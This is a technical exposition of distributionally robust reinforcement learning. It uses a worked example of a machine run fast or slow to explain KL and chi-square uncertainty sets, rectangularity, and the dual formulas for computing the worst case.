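# Distributionally robust reinforcement learning under KL and chi-square model uncertainty

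## Environment mismatch and the robust objective

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns, from trial and error, which actions bring the most reward over time. Training usually takes place in a simulator, because mistakes on real equipment are expensive and sometimes dangerous. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning accounts for differences between the simulator and the real world. The designer specifies a set of environments around the simulator and looks for the behaviour whose worst result across the set is as good as possible. The environments differ in their probability distributions over what happens after each action, hence the word "distributionally". Two common sets are the KL ball and the chi-square ball, which contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the simulator's own, measured by the KL or chi-square divergence.

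### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has S states (the possible situations of the system), A actions, and a table of transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step also yields a reward r(s, a), which theorists scale to lie between 0 and 1.

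A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value function V(s; π, P) is the expected total discounted reward when the system starts in state s, follows policy π and has transition probabilities P. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so that a single finite number can summarize an endless stream of rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward seven steps ahead counts for a little less than half, and a reward of 1 at every step forever has a total value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general, if no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ). This quantity is also called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps that matter.

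Values obey a simple accounting rule, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the reward now plus γ times the expected value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over s′, where a is the policy's action in s.

Replacing the policy's action on the right-hand side with the best action gives an equation for the best achievable value. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the classical way to solve it, which is to start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. Both the equation and this method require the table P. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, call the need for precisely known probabilities a restrictive assumption, and a small example shows why.

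### A machine that runs fast or slow

A machine has two states, working and broken, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Running a working machine fast gives a reward of 1 per step but carries a 1% chance per step of permanent breakdown. Running it slowly gives a reward of 0.8 per step with no risk of breakdown. A broken machine gives no reward.

If q is the chance of breakdown at fast speed, the Bellman equation for always running fast is V = 1 + 0.9(1 − q)V, which gives V = 1/(0.1 + 0.9q). At q = 0.01, V = 1/0.109 = 9.17. Always running slow gives 0.8/0.1 = 8. Mixing the two does not help, since one slow step followed by fast running is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 9.17 = 9.06. An ordinary learning algorithm with enough data from this simulator will therefore run the machine fast.

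Now suppose the real machine breaks down 5% of the time. Fast running is worth 1/0.145 = 6.90, while slow running is still worth 8. The policy that was best in the simulator is now the worse one by 1.1, and more simulator data would not have helped, because the data were accurate about the simulator. Four percentage points do this much damage because the error recurs at every step. The machine's expected life at full speed falls from 100 steps to 20, which is no longer long compared with the ten steps over which reward mostly counts. (The two policies change places at a breakdown chance of about 2.8%.)

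### Where the mismatch comes from

Real systems differ from their simulators in many small ways. For a mobile robot, Panaganti and Kalathil (2022) list friction, mass, sensor noise and action delays in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, and note that the real parameters may drift over time. The loss in performance can be large. In *Estimate, Don't Imitate* (2026), a robot policy for turning a polystyrene cube succeeded in 99.2% of simulated episodes but reached only 19 of 25 goals (76%) on the real robot, where episodes took about three times as many control steps. The main difference was in the dynamics. The same actions turned the real cube too far or not far enough. Changed transitions do not explain the whole drop, because the policy also acted on an imperfect estimate of the cube's position and the cube's corners wore down during the trials.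 With only 25 trials, the measured success rate is also uncertain by about 17 percentage points either way.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and the real environment, from the performance gap, the difference in a given policy's results between them. When the machine's breakdown chance rises from 1% to 5%, the reality gap is the same for both policies, but the performance gap is 2.27 for the fast policy and zero for the slow one. We can therefore get a good result on the real machine either by improving the simulator or by choosing a policy whose results depend less on the simulator's errors. Robust learning takes the second route, which matters because, according to the same survey, a perfect copy of the real dynamics is neither achievable nor necessary.

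An older reason to distrust the table P comes from operations research, where analysts estimate transition probabilities from historical records and then plan as if the estimates were exact. Iyengar (2002) objected to this practice in *Robust dynamic programming* because the optimal policy is quite sensitive to errors in those probabilities. Estimation error shrinks as data accumulate, so a set of plausible models built from records can shrink with it. But drawing more samples from a simulator doesn't correct a wrong friction coefficient, so the set has to stay wide enough to cover the difference between the simulator and the real environment.

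### Which differences count

The theory covers changes in the transition probabilities. The states, actions and rewards stay the same, and the policy still sees the true state. Panaganti and Kalathil remark that one could put a similar set around the reward function, and that this would change the number of samples needed only by a constant factor. Leaving out observation errors is a more serious restriction. If a camera misreads the position of a cube, the policy no longer knows which state it is in, and a larger set of transition models is not designed for that.

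The method also does not cover a badly specified goal. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes a dynamics gap from an objective gap, in which the simulator counts an episode as a success even though it would fail in reality. For example, an inserted part may reach the right depth but not hold in a real fixture. The remedy for an objective gap is to redefine success. For a dynamics gap, the survey suggests replaying identical commands in simulation and on hardware, comparing the responses, and correcting the simulator or randomising its physics during training.

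### The robust objective

Call the simulator's transition probabilities the nominal model, P₀, and let U be the uncertainty set, the collection of transition models for which the designer wants to be prepared. The robust value of a policy is its value under the worst model in U, and the robust objective is to make that as large as possible:

maximise over π the quantity min over P in U of V(s; π, P).

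The robust objective fixes the policy first and then takes the worst model in U for that particular policy. Iyengar describes this as an adversary who observes the decision maker's choice and then picks the least favourable probabilities. The adversary is hypothetical, but planning against it gives a guarantee that the policy earns at least its robust value on average if the true model lies anywhere in U. The guarantee no longer applies if the true model lies outside U.

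For the machine, suppose U contains every breakdown chance from 0 to 5% at fast speed, and slow running is always safe. This set is an illustration, simpler than a KL or chi-square ball. The robust value of fast running is 6.90 and that of slow running is 8, so the robust policy runs slow. With randomisation, the designer instead draws a new breakdown chance for each training episode and maximises the average result. If the draw is uniform between 0 and 5%, fast running averages 8.26, so the policy that maximises the average runs fast.

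| Policy | Nominal model (1%) | Average over 0–5% | Worst case over 0–5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 9.17 | 8.26 | 6.90 |
| Always slow | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The average is the right criterion for someone who owns many machines and believes the uniform draw describes them, while the worst case suits someone who owns one machine or has no grounds for weighting the possibilities in any particular way. Much of the disagreement about robust methods is about this choice and about how wide U should be, since a careless choice of U makes the worst case absurdly bad.

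The usual references for this formulation are Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). The underlying idea came from optimisation, where *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) studied problems whose data are known only to lie in a given set and whose constraints must hold for every value in it. Iyengar applied this approach to sequential decisions and also drew on economists' work about decision makers who hold a set of prior beliefs. The formulation also has roots in robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in the model of the system. Nilim and El Ghaoui's earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, presents the problem as a game between a controller, who minimises cost, and nature,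 which maximises it.

Satia and Lave had already published work on worst-case planning with uncertain transitions in 1973, using uncertainty sets bounded by linear inequalities. According to Iyengar, their work gave no method for building the set from data, and the resulting problems were at least ten times as hard to solve as ordinary ones. The two later treatments used sets derived from statistical confidence regions, including KL balls, for which planning takes only slightly more computation than usual. Iyengar also identified rectangularity, the condition that makes step-by-step planning valid by letting the worst model vary independently at each state-action pair.

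### The benchmark for ordinary learning

Planning assumes that the nominal model is known, but a learner has only samples from it. The simplest setting for studying how many samples the learner needs is the generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any chosen state and action. The learner therefore does not have to explore to reach rare states. The sample complexity is the number of sampled transitions needed to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best from every starting state.

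For ordinary reinforcement learning that number is about

SA / ((1−γ)³ ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues present both halves of the result. A simple plug-in method, which estimates the transition table from counts and then plans as if the estimate were exact, succeeds with this many samples, and no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer on every problem. The lower bound goes back to Azar and colleagues in 2013. Matching it took longer: Panaganti and Kalathil recount a series of papers that reached the bound first for small ε only, and by 2020 for the whole meaningful range up to 1/(1−γ).

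The fast machine shows where the cube in the formula comes from. Chen and colleagues use the same two-state process to prove the lower bound in its simplest form. The value of fast running is V = 1/(1 − γ + γq), and its slope with respect to q has size γV². When q is no larger than about 1−γ, V is of the order of 1/(1−γ), so an error in q causes an error in V roughly 1/(1−γ)² times as large. To know V to within ε, the learner must therefore know q to within about (1−γ)²ε. With N trials, the error in an estimate of q is about √(q/N), which is √((1−γ)/N) when q is close to 1−γ. Setting the two equal gives N of about 1/((1−γ)³ε²) for each of the SA state-action pairs.

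For the machine, the slope of V with respect to the breakdown chance is about 76, so an error of 0.5 in V corresponds to an error of 0.0066 in the breakdown chance. About 230 trials at fast speed reduce the standard error to that level. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples required, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the general bound by a thousand. The transition table has S²A entries, but the number of samples required grows only with SA, so a learner can find a good policy well before it has an accurate table.

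### Two costs

A robust learner can draw the same samples from the same simulator as a standard learner, but its policy is judged by its worst value over U instead of its value under P₀. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether finding a policy within ε of the best robust one takes more samples than the benchmark.

The robust policy also earns less than the ordinary one if the simulator was right all along. For the machine, the difference is 9.17 − 8 = 1.17, or about 13%. Extra samples do not reduce this loss, since even a designer who knew P₀ exactly would incur it by preparing for models that turned out not to apply. Robust learning can require extra data even where the robust and ordinary policies coincide, because the learner still has to establish that they do. The amount depends on the shape of U as well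 as its width. Shi and colleagues found that for sets based on total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions), robust learning never needs more samples than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors, and sometimes needs fewer, while for chi-square sets it can need far more.

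## KL and chi-square balls as sets of plausible environments

To build U, the designer needs a measure of how far a candidate transition model lies from the nominal one. Take a single state and action. Let p be the nominal distribution over next states and q a candidate, a distribution that the real environment might follow instead. The two divergences are

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(s′) log( q(s′) / p(s′) )

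χ²(q‖p) = Σ p(s′) ( q(s′) / p(s′) − 1 )²

where both sums run over the next states and the logarithm is natural. The ratio q(s′)/p(s′) is the factor by which the candidate makes s′ more or less likely. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio under the candidate's probabilities. Chi-square averages the squared relative change under the nominal ones. Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, and the order of the arguments matters. If the nominal chance of breakdown is 1% and the candidate's is 5%, chi-square is 0.16. With the roles exchanged it is 0.034.

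The chi-square ball of radius σ contains every q with χ²(q‖p) ≤ σ, and the KL ball of radius δ contains every q with KL(q‖p) ≤ δ. The designer places such a ball around the nominal next-state distribution p of each state-action pair, and U contains every transition model whose next-state distributions all lie in their respective balls. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) treats both divergences as f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio q/p under p. The L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance, is also an f-divergence.

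When only two next states are possible, chi-square simplifies to (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)), where p and q now stand for the probability of one of them. The standard deviation of a single yes-or-no draw is √(p(1 − p)), so a ball of radius σ lets the probability move by up to √σ standard deviations. With σ = 0.16, a nominal 50% can become anything from 30% to 70%, and the fast machine's 1% can rise to about 5%.

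### How the two radii compare

For small changes, KL is about half of chi-square. If x = q/p − 1 is the relative change, KL is the nominal average of (1 + x) log(1 + x), which expands to x + x²/2 − x³/6 + … The average of x is zero because both distributions sum to one, and the average of x² is chi-square. A KL ball of radius δ therefore resembles a chi-square ball of radius 2δ as long as the cubic and higher terms are small.

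Those terms depend on the relative change, which can be enormous for a rare event even when its probability changes by only a few percentage points. Moving a probability from 50% to 70% gives a chi-square of 0.16 and a KL of 0.082, which is close to half the chi-square. Moving it from 1% to 5% gives the same chi-square but a KL of only 0.041. The table continues the fast machine example.

| Breakdown chance in the candidate (nominal 1%) | Chi-square | KL | KL as a share of chi-square |
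|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.00010 | 0.000049 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 0.010 | 0.0039 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 0.041 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 99 | 4.6 | 0.05 |

A KL ball therefore allows larger increases in the probability of rare events than a chi-square ball with the "matching" radius. If an event's nominal probability p is one in a million, a KL ball of radius 0.1 contains models in which its probability is 1.2%, while a chi-square ball of radius 0.2 allows at most 0.045%. As p shrinks, the chi-square limit falls roughly as √p, but the KL limit falls only as 1/log(1/p). Doubling the KL radius to get the chi-square radius is safe only if σ is well below the probability of the events that matter.

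For every σ, the chi-square ball of radius σ lies inside the KL ball of radius log(1 + σ). Because the logarithm is concave, the KL divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) under q, is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p under q. That average equals 1 + χ², so KL is at most log(1 + χ²). No similar containment holds in the other direction without a lower limit on p.

### Next states that the balls exclude

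If the nominal model p gives a next state zero probability and a candidate q gives it positive probability, the ratio q/p is infinite there, and so are both divergences. No finite radius is large enough to include such a candidate in the ball. Li, Wang and Si (2025) write this exclusion into their definition of the set in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

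The restriction is most severe for a deterministic transition. All the nominal probability is then on one next state, so the ball contains only the nominal transition. Putting KL or chi-square balls around a deterministic simulator therefore gives ordinary planning, with no protection against model error. Yet a physics simulator with a wrong friction coefficient typically makes an error that these balls exclude, because it predicts one position for the object with certainty and the real object ends up in another.

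Rounding a small breakdown probability to zero can change the robust policy, as the machine example shows. With σ = 0.16, fast running has a robust value of about 6.9. Slow running keeps its value of 8, because the simulator gives it no chance of breakdown and so does every model in the ball. If the simulator instead gave slow running a 0.1% chance of breakdown, the worst case in the ball would be 1.4% and the robust value would drop to 7.1. At 0.2%, the worst case would be 2% and the value 6.8, so the robust policy would run fast.

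A total variation ball has no such restriction, because it limits how much probability moves, not the ratio of new to nominal probabilities. A ball of radius 0.05 allows a breakdown probability of up to 5% at slow speed and 6% at fast speed. The robust values are then 5.5 and 6.5, so the robust policy runs fast. However, the ball also allows jumps to next states that are physically impossible. A Wasserstein ball also permits new next states, but it weights the probability moved by the distance between states, so less probability can move to remote states than to nearby ones.

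Models in a KL or chi-square ball cannot add next states, but they can remove unlikely ones even when the radius is small. Removing a next state of probability p requires a radius of p/(1 − p) in chi-square and log(1/(1 − p)) in KL, both about 0.01 when p is 1%. If the reward comes from such a rare state, a very small radius is enough for the worst-case model to leave it out.

### The radius at which a rare event becomes certain

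At the other extreme, a large enough ball contains the distribution that puts all its probability on one next state. If the nominal probability of that state is p, its KL divergence is log(1/p). For chi-square, the state itself contributes (1 − p)²/p and the others together contribute 1 − p, which add up to 1/p − 1. These are the thresholds for some values of p:

| Nominal probability | KL radius | Chi-square radius |
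|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

For the fast machine, a KL radius of 4.6 means planning for a breakdown on the first step, which leaves a value of 1. A chi-square radius of 4.6 allows a breakdown probability of only about 22%. Reusing a chi-square radius as a KL radius without converting it can therefore make the problem much harsher than intended.

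Once the radius reaches the threshold for the least likely next state, the ball contains every distribution over the next states that the nominal model allows, so increasing the radius further has no effect. The nominal probabilities then matter only in which of them are zero. Every state-action pair has reached this point when the radius is log(1/p_min) for KL or 1/p_min − 1 for chi-square, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. Pairs whose least likely next state has a probability above p_min reach it at a smaller radius.

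### Rectangular sets

Each state-action pair has its own ball, so a distribution can be chosen from each ball independently of the others. This makes U rectangular in Iyengar's sense, or (s,a)-rectangular. The name comes from rectangles, where any horizontal position can be combined with any vertical one.

In a state-rectangular, or s-rectangular, set, the adversary chooses independently in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. Li and colleagues build such a set by requiring the divergences of all A actions in a state to sum to at most A times the radius. The adversary can therefore exceed the radius for some actions if it stays below it for others.

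The shared budget can make it better to choose actions at random. With separate balls, each action's worst distribution stays the same however often the policy uses the action, so the policy can always take the action with the best worst case. With a shared budget, the adversary can use the whole budget against a policy that always takes one action, while mixing actions forces it to spread the damage among them.

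Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example that can be solved by hand. The decision maker tries to leave a state that gives no reward. Action A succeeds with probability p and is then worth 1, while action B succeeds with probability 1 − p and is then worth 2. The uncertainty set allows any p between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is ½. Always choosing the same action guarantees nothing, because the adversary can set its chance of success to zero. Choosing A with probability √3 − 1, about 73%, and B otherwise guarantees an expected return of about 0.85.

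KL and chi-square balls are also convex, so a policy that looks only at the current state is enough. Memory can help when the set is not convex. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two buttons always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always to 0, and the decision maker presses a button every second step. With γ = 0.9, choosing by a fair coin flip each time guarantees a discounted return of 2.37. A policy with memory can flip the coin once, see which button is right, and press that one from then on, which guarantees 4.29. Memory helps here because the set contains only the two models and nothing between them. If it also contained the model in which each button works half the time, there would be nothing to learn in that model, and memory would not raise the guarantee.

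Rectangularity also helps when the system drifts. Grand-Clément shows that, for a convex rectangular set, the optimal guarantee is the same whether the transitions stay fixed or change from step to step within the set. The same holds when the environment draws a new transition model at random at every step from an unknown distribution. Only the average model affects the expected reward, so the problem reduces to the one with a fixed model. Some authors reserve the name "distributionally robust Markov decision process" for the case with random draws.

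### Why other sets are hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that planning for a general uncertainty set is NP-hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the problem remains NP-hard even when the set is convex. Even approximating the worst-case value of a given policy is NP-hard, according to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026).

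Grand-Clément's proof, which adapts one by Goh and colleagues, shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, an NP-hard problem that asks whether some round trip through a network of n places joined by one-way roads visits every place exactly once. In the proof, each place becomes a state, the reward is 1 at the starting place and 0 elsewhere, and the decision maker has no choices. The uncertainty set contains every transition model that uses only the existing roads and in which the probabilities of entering each place add up to one. The adversary tries to delay the return to the starting place for as long as possible. The condition on entering probabilities limits the average return time to n steps, so the value cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that number only if a complete round trip exists. Computing the worst case would therefore solve the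 Hamiltonian cycle problem.

The condition on entering probabilities makes the problem hard because it ties the transitions out of each state to those out of all the others. Without it, the adversary could choose the best transition at each state separately, and its problem would be an ordinary Markov decision process with the adversary as the planner.

Rectangularity is nearly necessary as well as sufficient. Grand-Clément proves that, among closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, discount factors and starting states only when the set is s-rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* makes the stronger claim that contracting robust Bellman operators do not exist for other sets. Grand-Clément's version is more precise, because the operator still exists for those sets and repeated application still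 converges, but to the value for a larger rectangular set that contains the original one. That value is still a valid guarantee for the original set, though it may be lower than necessary.

### Worst everywhere at once

The main objection to rectangular models is also that they allow this larger set. Suppose a warm day makes a machine less reliable in one operating condition and more reliable in another. Both conditions share the same temperature, but a rectangular set includes a model with hot-day reliability in the first and cold-day reliability in the second, and the robust policy prepares for that combination. With hundreds of states, the worst model combines hundreds of unfavorable changes that no single cause could produce together.

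Li and colleagues illustrate the objection with a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, demand may be low whenever the shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, as if customers reacted to the order. They recommend s-rectangular sets as more realistic because demand should not depend on the order. But their own divergence ball only limits the total deviation over all orders, and still permits a different demand distribution for each. Demand may also vary with the stock level in whatever way is worst for the shop, because different stock levels are different states.

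Goyal and Grand-Clément (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, respond by modelling the common causes directly. They write the next-state distribution of every state-action pair as a weighted average of r basic distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′), summed over i = 1, …, r.

The weights u are known and fixed, and the factors w are uncertain. Changing a factor changes the transition distribution of every state-action pair that uses it, so the adversary can no longer choose each pair's distribution separately. If each factor varies independently of the others, a condition called r-rectangularity, planning is efficient again and some optimal policy is deterministic. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is a special case with one factor per pair. Neither s-rectangularity nor r-rectangularity implies the other.

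They tested the idea on two small problems. The first is a machine with eight stages of wear and two repair states, where the choice is to repair or do nothing (r = 12, discount factor 0.8). In the second, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient with five states of health and a risk of death (r = 8, discount factor 0.95). For both, they built a factor set and an s-rectangular set around the same nominal model and limited the change in any one entry to 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09. They computed the robust policy for each set and scaled all rewards so that the ordinary optimal policy earns 100 under the nominal model. They also averaged each policy's reward over 10,000 random models whose entries varied independently. These are the results at 0.09:

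| Problem and robust policy | Nominal model | Worst case over its own set | Average over random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, factor set | 100 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| Machine, s-rectangular set | 97.8 | 86.6 | 95.8 |
| Drug dose, factor set | 92.9 | 36.6 | 73.8 |
| Drug dose, s-rectangular set | 89.6 | 38.7 | 64.9 |

On the machine problem, the factor-based policy was identical to the ordinary optimal policy at all three limits. Its lead therefore shows only that factor-based planning did not give up reward where there was little to gain. The s-rectangular policy gave up 2.2 points under the nominal model to raise its worst case by 1.2, from 85.5 to 86.6, and it was randomised in every run.

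The drug problem is a better test, and its result is mixed. The factor-based policy lost 7.1 points and improved its worst case by 0.9, from 35.6 to 36.6. The s-rectangular policy lost 10.4 points and improved its worst case by 7.2, from 31.5 to 38.7, a larger gain per point lost. The factor-based policy did much better on the random models, but neither policy was meant to maximise an average over random models, and that average tends to favour whichever policy stays closer to the ordinary one. The two worst cases are not comparable because each is taken over that policy's own set, and Goyal and Grand-Clément do not report how either robust policy does on the other's set. They also limited absolute changes in the probabilities instead of using KL or chi-square balls, so the experiments are evidence about the independence assumption and not about the shape of the ball.

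The factor model is also restrictive. Its weights are fixed, so the set excludes shifts in how strongly a state depends on each factor. The factors must vary independently, so the original objection still applies, though to a lesser degree. Finding the factors requires approximately factorising the nominal model, and the algorithm that Goyal and Grand-Clément used finds only a local optimum. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) relaxes the structure somewhat by letting one group of states follow the factor model while the rest vary independently.

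Grand-Clément's later notes also limit the positive results, describing factor sets as intractable in general and giving an example with two states, two actions and a single factor in which the best policy needs memory. The notes conflict with the earlier paper because they allow rewards to depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. With a single factor, the next state has the same distribution whatever the decision maker does, so if rewards depend only on the current state and action, the best policy always chooses the action with the larger immediate reward.

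## Computing the worst case over a ball

Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, finding the worst transition model reduces to a separate problem at each state-action pair. Let p be the nominal distribution over next states at one pair, and let V(s′) be the value of arriving in s′. The ordinary Bellman equation uses the average E_p[V] = Σ p(s′) V(s′). The robust version replaces it with

min over q in the ball of E_q[V] = Σ q(s′) V(s′).

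Computing the worst case requires a search over distributions. Chen and colleagues point out that repeating this search for every state-action pair, in every pass of a planning algorithm, can take a lot of computation. Lagrangian duality turns the minimisation over distributions into a maximisation over a single number, and Iyengar derived this one-variable form for both the KL and chi-square balls in 2005.

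### The KL ball

Lagrangian duality replaces a constraint with a price. Instead of requiring q to stay in the ball, charge λ for each unit of KL divergence and refund λδ, the price of the permitted amount:

E_q[V] + λ (KL(q‖p) − δ), with λ ≥ 0.

For any q in the ball, the added term is zero or negative, so for every λ, minimising the whole expression over all distributions gives a lower bound on the worst case. Since the ball is convex and p lies strictly inside it, the highest of these bounds equals the worst case.

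For a fixed λ the minimisation has an explicit solution. Set the derivative with respect to each q(s′) to zero, with a second multiplier ν that keeps the probabilities summing to one:

V(s′) + λ log(q(s′)/p(s′)) + λ = ν.

So q(s′) equals p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) times a constant that is the same for every next state. Dividing by the total fixes the constant:

q(s′) = p(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) / E_p[exp(−V/λ)].

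This reweighting is usually called exponential tilting. It raises the probability of next states with low values and lowers the probability of those with high values. A large λ barely changes p, while a small λ moves most of the probability to the worst outcomes.

To get the dual, take the logarithm of q(s′)/p(s′), which is −V(s′)/λ − log E_p[exp(−V/λ)], and average it under q. This gives λ KL(q‖p) = −E_q[V] − λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)]. Substituted into the priced expression, it cancels the term E_q[V] and leaves

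worst case = max over λ ≥ 0 of −λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] − λδ.

Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use this formula in each update of their planning algorithm. Evaluating the function at one λ takes a single pass through the next states, and the function is concave in λ, so a simple search finds its maximum. At the best λ, the tilted distribution lies on the edge of the ball, unless the radius is so large that the ball contains a distribution concentrated on the lowest-valued next states. In that case, the best λ is zero and the worst case is the lowest value.

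For the fast machine, the next state is either working, with value V, or broken, with value 0. Tilting multiplies the odds of breakdown by exp(V/λ). With δ = 0.05, the best λ is 3.812, which multiplies the odds by 5.8 and raises the breakdown probability from 1% to 5.51%. The value of always running fast falls from 9.17 to 1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0551) = 6.68. In the dual, the average of exp(−V/λ) is 0.1814, so the worst-case next value is −3.812 × log 0.1814 − 3.812 × 0.05 = 6.32, and 1 + 0.9 × 6.32 matches 6.68 to within rounding.

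### The chi-square ball

Here it is easier to work with the relative change x(s′) = q(s′)/p(s′) − 1. Its average under p is zero, and the average of its square is at most σ. The expected value under q is then

E_q[V] = E_p[V] + E_p[x (V − E_p[V])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term cannot be lower than −√σ times the standard deviation of V. Hence

E_q[V] ≥ E_p[V] − √(σ Var_p(V)).

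Equality requires x(s′) to be −√σ times the number of standard deviations by which V(s′) exceeds the average. The relative change is therefore linear in V, whereas the KL ball gives an exponential. For the machine with σ = 0.1, the breakdown probability rises to 0.01 + √(0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 4.15%, and the value of running fast falls to 7.28.

The straight line fails, however, when some next state's value lies more than 1/√σ standard deviations above the average. The relative change then falls below −1, which makes that state's probability negative. Suppose an action leads to a value of 0 with probability 1%, 8 with probability 98%, and 18 with probability 1%. With σ = 0.1, the formula assigns the value 18 a probability of −1.5%. The resulting lower bound, 7.62, is still valid, but every distribution in the ball gives a higher expected value.

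The remedy is to put a price μ(s′) ≥ 0 on each constraint q(s′) ≥ 0. These prices act like deductions from V, and the dual becomes the maximum over μ ≥ 0 of

E_p[V − μ] − √(σ Var_p(V − μ)).

This seems to bring back one unknown per next state, but the best prices have a simple form, which Shi and colleagues take from Iyengar. A price is positive only where the worst distribution has zero probability. Let α be the level of V at which the straight line reaches zero probability. Below α, the probability is positive and the price is zero. Above α, the price is exactly the amount that brings the value down to α. So V − μ is just V capped at α, written [V]_α, and only α remains to be found:

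worst case = max over α of E_p[[V]_α] − √(σ Var_p([V]_α)),

where α ranges from the lowest to the highest value of V. The function rises to a single peak, so the search is again easy. The worst distribution gives each next state a probability proportional to p(s′) max(α − V(s′), 0), as long as the ball is too small to contain a distribution concentrated on the lowest-valued states.

In the windfall example the best α is 10.6. The worst model removes the windfall, raises the probability of the zero outcome to 4.0%, and has an expected value of 7.68. Raising the windfall to 18 million would not change this expected value, because the worst model gives the windfall zero probability. Under KL, by contrast, the worst model keeps some probability on every next state as long as λ is above zero, because exponential weights are always positive.

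### A penalty on spread

When the radius is small enough, no next state reaches the cap, and the chi-square worst case is exactly E_p[V] − √(σ Var_p(V)). The KL formula has no such closed form, but for a small radius the best λ is large, and the logarithm can then be expanded in powers of 1/λ:

−λ log E_p[exp(−V/λ)] = E_p[V] − Var_p(V)/(2λ) + κ₃/(6λ²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation of V from its mean. Keep the first two terms, subtract λδ and maximise. The best λ is √(Var_p(V)/(2δ)), and the worst case is approximately

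E_p[V] − √(2δ Var_p(V)).

This is the chi-square formula with σ replaced by 2δ, as expected, since KL is about half of chi-square for small changes. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey of one-step decisions under uncertain distributions, prove the same expansion for every f-divergence whose defining function is smooth near a ratio of one. *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) gives the constant under the square root as 2 divided by that function's second derivative at one, which is 2 for KL and 1 for chi-square. The expansion does not apply to total variation, whose defining function has a kink at one. Its worst case is a capped average minus the radius times the gap between the cap and the lowest value, which penalises the range of V instead of its variance.

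A robust learner therefore penalizes spread in the value of the next state, measured over one step under the nominal model. Of two actions with the same reward and the same average next value, it prefers the one whose next values vary less, and an action with a deterministic next state has no penalty. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so halving the penalty requires cutting the radius to a quarter. Even a chi-square radius of 0.001 raises the machine's worst-case breakdown probability by almost a third, to 1.31%.

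Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, without using the ball, can give a better option a lower score. In the windfall example, replacing the windfall of 18 with an ordinary 8 raises the average minus √0.1 standard deviations from 7.62 to 7.67, whereas the true worst case falls from 7.68 to 7.67. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes the robust objective as penalising only downside risk and as coherent, a term from finance. Coherence requires, among other things, that an option at least as good in every outcome never scores lower, and planning over many steps also relies on this property.

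In one-step problems, the worst case over a set of distributions has the further advantage of being convex in the decision whenever the loss is. The variance of a convex loss need not be convex, so minimising an average plus a variance penalty can be hard. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) therefore proposes the robust objective as a convex substitute for the average loss plus its standard deviation.

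### Why matching radii give different answers

The table pairs each chi-square radius with a KL radius half as large, since the expansions suggest that the two should have about the same effect. For the fast machine, however, a KL radius of 0.05 and a chi-square radius of 0.1 have noticeably different effects.

| Chi-square radius | KL radius | Breakdown chance, chi-square | Breakdown chance, KL | Value of fast, chi-square | Value of fast, KL |
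|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.31% | 1.33% | 8.94 | 8.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.00% | 2.15% | 8.48 | 8.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.15% | 5.51% | 7.28 | 6.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.9% | 22.2% | 5.04 | 3.34 |

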